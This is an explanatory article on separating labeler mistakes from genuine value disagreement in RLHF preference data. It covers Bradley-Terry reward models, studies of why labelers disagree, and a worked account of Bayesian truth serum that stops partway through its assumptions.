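# Separating labeler mistakes from genuine value disagreement in preference data

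## Why a mistaken label and a dissenting label look the same

Preference data record the choices that people, called labelers, make between two responses from an AI system. Developers train language models on these choices so that the models give more of the responses people like. Labelers often disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some disagreement comes from labelers who skimmed or misread, and some from labelers who read closely and want different things from an AI system. Developers would usually like to discard the misreadings and keep the differences in values, but they can't tell from a single label whether it reflects a mistake or a different value.

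Several methods try to help separate mistakes from genuine disagreement. Bayesian truth serum asks labelers to give their own answers and predict one another's, then rewards answers that turn out more common than predicted. Peer prediction pays labelers based on how their reports compare statistically with other labelers' reports. Developers can also use simpler checks, such as showing the same item twice, asking for a reason, or including a question whose answer they already know. Following a label from the click to the trained model helps show why developers need these methods.

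### From a choice to a reward model

The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps, as described in Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Labelers then compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model on those comparisons to score any response. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly.

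A labeler sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Sometimes the labeler uses a scale from "slightly" to "much" better, but developers often reduce these ratings to a plain choice before training. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, in which case the label still records which of the two was better.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives every response a score $r$, and the probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference:

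$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A difference of 0.85 gives the higher-scored response a 70% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. To fit the scores, the developer searches for the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. If 100 labelers compare A and B and 70 pick A, the best fit for that pair alone puts A ahead by 0.85.

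The formula gives each response one score and has no term for the labeler. It treats the choices of the 30 people who picked B as random departures from a ranking that everybody shares. Lambert describes choices as "a noisy reflection" of underlying strengths. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explicitly states the assumption that all labelers are identical and the noise is the same everywhere. Some variants of the formula add a reliability number for each labeler and give erratic labelers less weight, which helps with carelessness. But these variants still measure reliability against one shared set of scores, so a labeler who consistently prefers something else can look unreliable.

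The assumption that disagreement is error goes back to the start of the modern pipeline. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula but added a fixed 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, because people still make errors when the better clip is obvious. The model therefore had a term for mistakes but none for differences in taste, which was probably fine for tasks like teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip.

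Assuming that all labelers share the same preferences works less well when people want different things. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call this the "preference homogeneity assumption". They prove that a mixture of groups, each of which follows the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, does not in general follow any single Bradley-Terry formula. In one example, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. Averaged over users, long and short summaries both score higher than medium ones, but a model trained on the pooled comparisons narrowly ranks medium first.

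Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, the fit recovers the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the observed shares. At best, a reward model learns that 70% of labelers chose A, but not why the other 30% didn't. Developers often discard even the shares by taking a majority vote first and training on the winner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that standard reward models favor one response about as decisively when labelers split as when they agree, and that training on every individual label did not fix this.

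### Mistakes, careless labels, non-attitudes and dissent

In a real comparison from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Response A says that physical discipline is not acceptable, and Response B lists some ways. Four hypothetical labelers all choose B.

The first labeler skims B, takes it for a list of humane training tips, and would switch to A on a second look. This label is a *mistake*, meaning the labeler would withdraw it, by their own standards, after reading carefully and understanding the question. The second is rushing to finish the batch and clicks without reading either response. This is a *careless label*, a mistake caused by low effort, and in the extreme it is random. The third reads both responses, has no opinion, and clicks B because the form requires a choice. Survey researchers call this a *non-attitude*. The fourth grew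 up with working dogs, thinks a firm tap on the nose is ordinary handling, and dislikes being lectured by software. If most labelers choose A, this label is *dissent*, meaning it departs from the majority and the labeler would stand by it after reflection.

The dataset records the same thing four times: B preferred to A.

These definitions judge a label against the labeler's own considered judgment. A label can therefore agree with the majority and still be a mistake, and a dissenter can be careful while believing something false about dogs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes tasks with one true label for everybody from tasks where the true label may differ from person to person. The pet comparison looks like the second kind. It is a *contested question*, one on which careful, informed people give different answers because their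 values differ.

Non-attitudes, where a labeler gives a score without having a settled view, are easy to underrate. In *Position*, a paper on whether preference labels measure preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for labelers who had scored an identical exchange more than once. One had scored a user's "Hello" and the model's stock greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. It is hard to believe that this labeler had a settled view of the greeting. Other cases in the paper are less clear. One labeler gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time. That person may have weighed real considerations differently each time, and it is unclear whether they would withdraw either score.

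Labels are also hard to classify when labelers read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If a labeler changes the answer once somebody explains the intended meaning, the original label was a mistake. If the labeler keeps the answer, the disagreement was about more than the meaning of the word.

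### Two worlds, one vote count

Suppose 100 labelers judge the pet comparison, and 70 choose A and 30 choose B.

A 70 to 30 vote for response A over response B can come from either mistakes or disagreement. Suppose all 100 labelers prefer A, but each label has a 30% chance of being wrong through haste or misreading, and 30 are wrong. The vote would be the same if nobody made a mistake, but 70 labelers thought an AI system should refuse to endorse hitting animals and 30 thought it should answer the question.

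If the 30 labels are mistakes, the developer should remove them and train on a unanimous preference for A. If they are dissent, removing them deletes the views of 30 people, and the developer might instead want to personalize the model or record the split.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices on one item determine only the overall lean. At 70/30, the lean is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, but the variance of labelers' stable leanings, which measures their lasting disagreement, could be anything from 0 (the first world) to 0.84 (the second). The share of labelers with no real preference could be anything from 0 to 60%, though a high value for either quantity lowers the maximum for the other. Ten thousand labels would estimate the 70% precisely but would not reveal the cause of the split. Any test that uses only the counts must give the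 wrong verdict at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

The 60% figure describes a third case, in which forty labelers prefer A and the other sixty have no view and flip a coin. Thirty flips land on A and thirty on B, so the split is again 70 to 30. The sixty could equally be careless labelers who never read the responses. Someone who picks at random chooses the majority answer half the time, so it takes sixty such labelers to produce thirty labels for B.

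Average agreement rates across a dataset can't separate mistakes from value disagreement either. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. They would agree at that rate if they all shared one view and got about 17% of labels wrong, or if they made no mistakes and their values split 83 to 17 on every item.

Extra data can separate mistakes from genuine disagreement, and repeated labels do so most clearly. For example, a developer could send the same item to the same labelers a month later, and offer a "no view" button to a separate group from the same population.

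| What is going on | Vote, A to B | Two different labelers disagree | Same labeler switches on the repeat | Would press "no view" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer A, 30% of labels are wrong | 70–30 | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Nobody errs, values differ | 70–30 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 prefer A, 60 have no view and flip a coin | 70–30 | 42% | 30% | 60% |

The 42% is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, the chance that two independent labels differ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two disagreement rates is always half the lasting disagreement. In the second row, the gap is 0.42 and the lasting disagreement is 0.84. The arithmetic assumes that labelers' errors are independent each time and that labelers don't remember their earlier answers. Saravanan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a dissenter from a labeler who misreads the instructions the same way every time,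 because both give consistent answers.

That is one reason to collect other evidence, such as several labels from each person, which show whether their unusual answers follow a pattern. Someone who clicks at random gives unusual answers on every topic, while the labeler with the working dogs may disagree with the majority only on animals and hunting. Shirali and colleagues show that even pairing each label with one other from the same person allows a partial correction to training.

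Asking labelers for reasons tests for mistakes more directly, because a person who has to explain a choice may notice that it was wrong. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had four labelers write a one-sentence explanation for every label they gave to 500 language-understanding items, then collected second-round judgments on whether the labels and explanations were valid. Discussion also seems to help. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. This suggests that a good part of their disagreement was not about values, although discussion can also make people give in.

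Known-answer questions catch people who are not reading. They work only where a correct answer exists, so they provide evidence about the labeler but not directly about the pet comparison. The remaining kind of evidence is the *meta-prediction*, a labeler's estimate of how others will answer. A dissenter may well know that most people will choose A, whereas someone who misread the question has less reason to expect disagreement and may predict that nearly everyone will agree with them.

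Preference datasets often lack the information needed to tell a mistake from dissent. The summarization team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) had to exclude two well-known datasets from its comparison of labeler groups. In PRISM, no two people rate the same item, and HelpSteer2 came with averaged scores and no labeler identities. Zhang and colleagues had to release HelpSteer2's individual labels separately.

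### Honest, careful and correct

People who discuss label quality tend to conflate three questions: whether the labeler reported what they actually thought, whether they formed that opinion carefully, and whether the answer is correct, if there is a correct answer.

A label can be honest, careful or correct without being all three. A labeler comparing two solutions to a sum can check both line by line, slip on a carry, and report the wrong one in good faith. That label is honest and careful but incorrect. A labeler who flips a coin is careless but still right half the time. And a labeler who reads the pet comparison closely and prefers B may still click A, having heard that the company drops people who disagree with the majority too often. That label is careful but dishonest, and no accuracy check will catch it.

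Correctness only partly applies to the pet comparison. Research could settle whether hitting a dog makes it more aggressive, but whether hitting a dog is acceptable is not a factual question. So on contested questions, a developer mostly has to rely on labelers being honest and careful, and payment schemes mainly affect honesty. They can also encourage care if a labeler who reads earns enough extra to make up for the effort.

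### Four ideas behind the payment schemes

Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction come out of economic theory, and their proofs rest on a handful of shared ideas.

A *signal* is the private information or opinion a labeler has before reporting. In the pet comparison, it is the labeler's impression that B is better. The theory takes signals as given and is about how to get people to reveal them. This matters for telling mistakes from dissent because a misreading also produces a signal. A labeler who mistook B for humane training tips and reports B is telling the truth under the theory.

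A *common prior* is the assumption that all labelers start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and differ only because they receive different signals. Suppose they all think it equally likely at first that 70% of people prefer A or that 30% do. A labeler who then finds that they prefer A treats this as evidence about other people and raises the probability of the first case to 70%. Their estimate of the share choosing A becomes 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. A labeler who prefers B arrives at 42% by the same reasoning. Labelers who prefer A therefore expect A to be more common than labelers who prefer B do, and the proofs rely heavily on this gap. If the two labelers come from communities with very different ideas of what most people think, the assumption is false and the gap may vanish or reverse.

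The *logarithmic scoring rule* is a way to pay for honest predictions. The labeler states a probability for each outcome and receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If a labeler believes there is a 70% chance that the next person will choose A, stating 70% earns, on average, 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. Stating 90% earns −0.76, because the score is very low when the person chooses B, and stating 50% earns −0.69. Labelers always maximize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. (The scores are never positive, so a payer adds a fixed sum.) The rule needs an observable outcome, and on a contested question there is none for which response is really better. Many of the methods therefore ask labelers about each other, since the next labeler's choice can be observed.

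In a *truthful equilibrium*, each labeler earns the most on average by reporting honestly, provided the others do too. For example, a scheme might pay a labeler a dollar whenever their choice matches that of another labeler picked at random. Under the prior above, someone who prefers B expects 58% of the others to prefer B as well. If those others are honest, honestly reporting B earns 58 cents on average, while reporting A earns 42.

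The guarantee doesn't rule out collusion. If all the labelers agree to click A every time without reading, they are also in equilibrium, and each earns the full dollar. The result also depends on the prior. Suppose everyone starts out knowing that a majority prefers A, with 60% and 80% equally likely. A labeler who prefers B still expects about 67% of the others to choose A. That labeler can therefore expect to earn about 67 cents by dishonestly choosing A but only 33 cents by honestly choosing B, which gives dissenters a reason to hide their preference.

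## Finding out why labelers disagree

Before designing payments for honest labeling, a developer should look at the comparisons labelers disagree on and work out why they disagree, because paying for honesty doesn't help when two honest people interpret a question differently. The developer should rewrite vague prompts, train labelers who misunderstood the task, and record real differences in values. Retraining a labeler whose values differ mostly teaches that person to hide their view.

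### What divides labelers in two preference datasets

The usual starting point is a taxonomy that Zhang and colleagues released in October 2024. They studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four labelers on each. The labelers chose the better response or a tie, and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons with three to five labelers on each. Its labelers scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness instead of comparing responses directly, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between the two scores as a preference.

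A comparison counted as divided if labelers disagreed about which response was better, unless they all reported only ties or slight preferences. By this standard, labelers were divided on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read 100 comparisons from each dataset on which labelers disagreed, and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new comparisons from each dataset by cause. A comparison can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

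| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Different layouts for a comparison of two hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
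| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | The pet comparison | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Faced with a garbled sum, one response gives up and the other guesses | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
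| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to push back on a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors in a response | A response names the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from labelers' errors. The table shows that divided comparisons usually contain something that reasonable people could disagree about. But the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses without asking the labelers, so the table doesn't show that the labelers disagreed for that reason.

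The "Errors" class covers errors in the AI's responses, not labelers' mistakes. One labeler may miss such an error, while another may notice but forgive it. The taxonomy has no category for a labeler who wasn't reading. If one person clicks at random on a pair with a long and a short response, the resulting disagreement looks like one about verbosity. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

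In a second study from the same month, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the causes differently. They examined a sample of Anthropic's public preference data and attributed 37% of the low-agreement comparisons to labelers setting different thresholds for the same flaw, 29% to labelers using different criteria, and 28% to the question being subjective.

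They also found plain mistakes. In one conversation, a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other activities. The original labeler preferred a response that offered more board games over one that suggested other activities.

Some bad labels came from the labeling form, which had no "both are bad" option. When both responses gave harmful or false advice, labelers had to pick one anyway, and even a careful labeler might as well choose at random. Offering a tie helps, but labelers then disagree about when to use it. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five labelers judged 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one labeler chose a tie while the other picked a side. When both labelers picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. A developer who counts every mismatch as a clash of preferences will therefore overestimate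 how often preferences clash.

### How reward models and AI judges handle divided comparisons

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't tend to give the two responses closer scores when labelers are divided than when they agree. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model's scores are closer in a randomly chosen divided comparison than in a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would get 0.5, and the standard reward models all did slightly worse, at 0.40 to 0.49.

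The researchers then trained reward models to predict a spread of opinion for each response instead of a single score. The best reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, and they picked the preferred response about as accurately as the standard models did. This is an improvement, but at 0.65 the model still gets the order wrong about one time in three. It can suggest which comparisons are worth rechecking.

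AI judges, which are language models prompted to choose the better response, did no better in 2024. The judge in this study picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref comparisons that divided labelers and 73.1% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when labelers were divided (57%) than when they agreed (65%). When labelers split over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge picked the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who uses such a judge to settle contested questions therefore adopts its biases as policy.

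Later work has mostly tried to predict how labelers split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) tunes AI judges to predict the distribution of human preferences instead of one winner. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that asking RLHF-trained models to reason step by step significantly improved their predictions of human disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on vote shares, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. It discards every comparison with an exactly even split, which may include some of the most contested ones.

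All of this helps a developer estimate how far labelers will split, but not why.

### The same comparisons in two formats

Some comparisons may be ambiguous and therefore hard for anyone to label. To test this, Dsouza and Kovatchev had people label the same material twice under different conditions (*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, 2025).

The study used 720 items from Anthropic's data, half from the "helpful" portion and half from the "harmless" portion, each with a conversation and two possible responses. The labelers were 33 graduate students with one hour of training. In one task, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared the two responses and said how much better the winner was. Two students labeled each item, and the same two did both tasks on it, at different times and in a different order. They judged "quality," which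 was deliberately left undefined in the instructions.

Overall agreement barely differed between the formats, with a kappa of 0.48 for separate ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. The study therefore doesn't support the common belief that comparisons produce cleaner data.

The two formats produced disagreement on mostly different items, though. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labelers were at least three points apart. About 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons met that standard, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same items. Chance alone would give roughly 0.10 to 0.15. The size of the disagreement on an item also correlated at only 0.2 between formats. The researchers conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of labelers than on the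 item.

Individual students also changed their verdicts. A student's ratings of two responses agreed with that student's own comparison of them 60% of the time. Two students who compared the same pair agreed 59% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved a tie. The preference reversed in 12% of cases for a single student and in 19% of cases between two students.

No labeler did the same task twice, so some of the apparent effect of format may be labelers' ordinary inconsistency. With only two labels per item, a single careless click can also make an item look ambiguous. I would trust the weaker conclusion that one split vote in one format is poor evidence of a contested question, and that a split that persists across formats is better evidence.

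Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried small language models as labelers, none larger than 8 billion parameters. The models disagreed with one another on almost entirely different items than the students did (overlap below 0.07). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in text classification. On texts that divided people, models disagreed more with one another and agreed much less with people. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it isn't clear which explains the difference. If the newer result carries over to preference data, disagreement among several AI models could be a cheap way to find vague items before people label them.

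### Labelers who read the criteria differently

A labeler can read every word, answer the same way every time, and still be answering a different question from everyone else.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of labelers misreading the task in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Labelers were supposed to judge the chatbot's response, but some judged the whole exchange. They systematically marked a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Repeated items don't expose this kind of mistake because the labeler makes it consistently.

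The researchers found this by fitting a small set of rules to each person's labels. They first listed concepts that might matter, such as "the model changes the subject", and had a language model mark which ones appeared in each conversation. They searched for combinations of concepts that predicted when a given labeler would say "unsafe", and compared those rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. A rule that fits one labeler but not the experts suggests what that labeler is doing differently. This method requires many labels per person. DICES has 350 from each labeler, whereas HelpSteer2 averages about 75.

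Two other patterns were harder to call mistakes. Some labelers marked a response unsafe when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark without objecting to it, and others did so when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called these responses safe, but the safety policy didn't clearly cover either case. Oesterling and colleagues reasonably attribute these disagreements to the policy.

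People can also agree on what "harmful" means but differ in how strictly they rate it. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four labelers ranked the categories of harm almost identically, though their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) similarly found that most disagreements about harmful prompts were between neighboring categories and did not cross the line between safe and harmful. Asking labelers to compare responses removes some of this disagreement, since a strict and a lenient labeler can still agree on which response is worse. The disagreement returns when one response is more helpful and the other is less harmful, because each labeler must then decide how much harm is too much.

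"Helpful" is worse because it combines several qualities that can conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One response lists possible causes, including a brain tumor, another sends the user to a doctor, and a third says not to worry. A labeler might prefer any of these, depending on whether they value accuracy, referral to experts or reassurance most.

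Labelers can apply such priorities quite consistently. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of stories and often disagreed. But for six of them, one quality of the stories tracked their overall choice well, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.83, which is higher than random clicking would produce.

Labelers who disagree only because they interpret "helpful" differently are neither being careless nor expressing different values, and clearer instructions may remove their disagreement. Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot adds "put medical accuracy first" to the instructions. A labeler who thought "helpful" meant "comforting" can start choosing the more accurate response without compromising their values. A labeler who thinks it is cruel to mention tumors to a tired person may do the same, but only because the instructions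 now require it. The dataset shows agreement in both cases, so a drop in disagreement after the instructions change is weak evidence that labelers disagreed only about the meaning of "helpful". It helps to ask labelers both which response fits the instructions and which they prefer, or to ask for their reasons, as *VariErr NLI* did.

Instructions can also become too precise. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of a research team that wanted high agreement among labelers on which television programs were violent. The team got it, but with a scheme that few viewers would have agreed with, because it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

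Sometimes labelers will disagree however clearly the policy is worded. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who judged AI responses about mental health disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Oesterling and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell a vague policy from a difference in values, since somebody has to choose what the clearer policy will say. Their method also identifies what labelers disagree about, but not why.

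### Matching the remedy to the cause

Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot and checking whether each disagreement comes from the task design, ambiguous instructions, or personal judgment that no clarification would change. Low agreement with other labelers is not enough to identify the cause. The AI-judge study with five labelers started with six, but the researchers dropped one because that person agreed with the others less (0.49) than the others agreed among themselves (0.56). The dropped labeler may have been careless, or may have valued different qualities in an answer.

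| Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has two reasonable meanings | The responses answer different questions, and the split shrinks when the prompt gives more context | Rewrite the item |
| Both responses are bad, or equally good | Labelers choose a tie or "both are bad" when the form allows it | Rewrite the item to offer those options |
| Vague criterion | Labelers are consistent but give different meanings for "helpful" or "harmful", and willingly switch once they know the intended one | Rewrite the instructions |
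| Labeler misunderstands the task | One person's unusual labels follow a rule that the instructions exclude | Retrain the labeler |
| Labeler overlooks an error in a response | The labeler switches after seeing the error | Retrain the labeler to check for such errors |
| Carelessness | Unusual labels follow no pattern and change on a repeat | Retrain or replace the labeler |
| Different tastes or values | The labeler understands the instructions and still stands by the choice | Keep the disagreement |

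## Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

A developer who has fixed the prompts and the instructions still needs labelers with unusual views to report those views. Paying labelers for agreement discourages this, because dissenters can earn more by hiding what they think.

Drazen Prelec, a behavioral economist at MIT, proposed Bayesian truth serum (BTS) in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). BTS rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so a minority answer can score as high as a majority answer, or higher. It needs no answer key, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance how opinions are distributed. Prelec's laboratory has since applied it to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

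### Two questions and two scores

Each labeler answers two questions about a comparison:

1. Which response is better, A or B?
2. What percentage of labelers will choose each one?

Once everybody has answered, the developer computes two numbers for each answer $k$. One is $\bar{x}_k$, the share of labelers who chose it. The other is $\bar{y}_k$, the geometric mean of the shares they predicted (multiply the $n$ predictions together and take the $n$th root). The *information score* compares them:

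$$\text{information score for answer } k = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

The information score is positive if the answer is more common than predicted and negative if it is less common. Everyone who gives the same answer gets the same score.

The formula uses the geometric mean because the proof relies on its logarithm being the average of the logarithms of the individual predictions. However, a single prediction of 0% makes the mean zero and leaves the formula undefined, so a developer has to keep predictions slightly away from 0% and 100%.

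The *prediction score* depends on the labeler's own predicted shares $y_k$:

$$\text{prediction score} = \sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

The prediction score is the logarithmic scoring rule, shifted so that a perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores below zero. If labelers split 70 to 30 for A, a labeler who predicted 75% for A scores −0.006, and one who predicted 95% scores −0.32.

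A labeler's total is the information score plus $\alpha$ times the prediction score, where $\alpha$ is any positive weight the developer chooses. At $\alpha = 1$, all the labelers' totals sum to zero, so the developer knows the full cost in advance. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) also proves that at this weight an honest prediction is exactly optimal in a group of any size, provided the others are honest. At any other weight, labelers in a finite group gain a little by slightly misreporting their predictions.

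### Why labelers should expect others to underestimate their answer

BTS works because a labeler's own opinion is evidence about other people's opinions. In the earlier example, everyone knows that a majority prefers A and thinks that majority is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. People who prefer B are twice as common in the first case (40%) as in the second (20%), so a labeler who prefers B considers the first case twice as likely. They expect B to get 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 20% = 33% of the vote.

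Labelers who prefer A reason the same way and expect B to get only 29%. The labeler who prefers B can work this out, so they expect the group's average prediction for B to fall between 29% and 33%, which is below their own estimate. Labelers on both sides therefore expect the group to underestimate the answer they prefer.

The information scores in this group are:

| Answer | If 60% prefer A | If 80% prefer A | Average expected by a labeler who prefers B |
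|---|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | +0.27 | −0.39 | +0.05 |
| A (dishonest) | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.06 |

Paying for matches rewarded this labeler for lying. Under BTS the honest answer pays better.

Prelec's coin example shows the same thing with more extreme beliefs. A coin is either fair or always lands heads, and both are equally likely. Each person in a large group sees one toss, reports the result and predicts what the others will report. Someone who saw tails knows that the coin is fair and predicts 50% tails. Someone who saw heads thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the coin always lands heads, and predicts 5/6 heads and 1/6 tails.

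Suppose the coin is fair, so half the group saw each side. The geometric mean of the predictions is √(1/2 × 1/6) = 0.289 for tails and √(1/2 × 5/6) = 0.645 for heads. Tails scores ln(0.5/0.289) = +0.55, and heads scores ln(0.5/0.645) = −0.26.

Someone who saw heads should expect a higher score from reporting heads, even though tails scores higher if the coin is fair. That person thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the coin always lands heads. If it does, everyone will report heads after predicting 83%, and heads will score ln(1/0.833) = +0.18. If the coin is fair, heads will score −0.26. An honest report of heads therefore scores 2/3 × 0.18 − 1/3 × 0.26 = +0.04 on average. A false report of tails has a one-third chance of scoring +0.55 and a two-thirds chance of being the only tails report in the group. Among 100 people, that would make tails 1% of the reports against a prediction of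 17%, for a score of −2.8. Lying therefore lowers the average score by about 1.7 points.

### What Prelec proved

Prelec's theorem has three parts, which hold in a very large group that meets the assumptions discussed below:

- Honest answers and honest predictions form a truthful equilibrium for any positive $\alpha$.
- In that equilibrium, expected information scores are never negative, and no other equilibrium gives labelers higher ones.
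- At $\alpha = 1$, an honest labeler's total equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual split of opinion, plus a constant that is the same for everyone.

The coin illustrates the last part. If the coin is fair, people who saw tails had given that possibility a probability of 1, and people who saw heads had given it 1/3. Including the prediction score, the totals are +0.55 for tails and −0.55 for heads, a gap of 1.10, or ln 3. BTS therefore ranks people by how well their opinion informed them about everybody else's. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under some technical conditions, payments must take this logarithmic form if they are to make honesty optimal, sum to zero and depend on a labeler's beliefs only through the probability they gave to the actual split.

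The proof assumes a very large group, where one labeler's report doesn't change the averages, so a labeler's prediction affects only their own prediction score. The logarithmic rule makes an honest prediction the best one.

The argument for the answer uses Bayes' rule. Pick any other labeler, say Dana, and compare the actual share of answer $k$ with the share she predicted:

$$\frac{\text{actual share of } k}{\text{Dana's predicted share of } k} = \frac{P(\text{actual split} \mid \text{Dana's opinion and one more } k)}{P(\text{actual split} \mid \text{Dana's opinion})}$$

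The right-hand side is the factor by which Dana's belief in the actual split would grow if she learned that one more person held opinion $k$. Suppose the coin always lands heads. Having seen heads once, Dana gives this a probability of 2/3. Hearing of one more heads would raise it to 4/5, a factor of 1.2. The actual share of heads, 100%, is also 1.2 times the 83% she predicted.

The denominator on the right doesn't depend on what the labeler reports. Choosing an answer $k$ therefore amounts to submitting the forecast of the actual split that somebody would make if they knew Dana's opinion and one more opinion, $k$. On average, the logarithmic rule gives the highest score to the forecast a person really believes. A labeler who prefers B and also knew Dana's opinion would believe the forecast based on Dana's opinion and one more opinion, B, so reporting B is best. The information score averages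 this over everyone in Dana's position, which doesn't change the conclusion.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) recasts the proof in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When all labelers answer honestly, the average information score equals how much one labeler's opinion reveals about the overall split to someone who already knows another labeler's opinion. If labelers agree on some other way of answering, such as clicking at random half the time, their answers reveal less and their information scores fall.

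The one exception is that if all the labelers report the opposite of what they think and adjust their predictions to match, their answers are just as informative and they earn the same as if they had been honest. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no method can avoid this unless the payer knows the prior, because a group that reverses its answers looks exactly like an honest group with the opposite opinions. This is probably not much of a threat in labeling, since all the labelers would have to reverse their answers together.

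A more realistic worry is that labelers all agree to click A without reading, which earns the maximum when payments reward agreement. Under BTS, if they all choose A and predict that 100% will do so, each gets an information score of ln(1/1) = 0. However, at $\alpha = 1$ an honest group's total scores also sum to zero, so colluding saves the labelers the reading without lowering the group's total. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 helps because, as Mytsyk and colleagues show, the group's total is then $(1 - \alpha)$ times the sum of its information scores, which is positive on average for an honest group and zero for a unanimous one.

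### What the theorem assumes

Prelec proves his theorem for an infinite population. He notes that it also holds for large enough finite groups, but the size needed depends on the common prior. A developer who doesn't know the prior can't work out whether 20 labelers are enough or whether 200 are needed.

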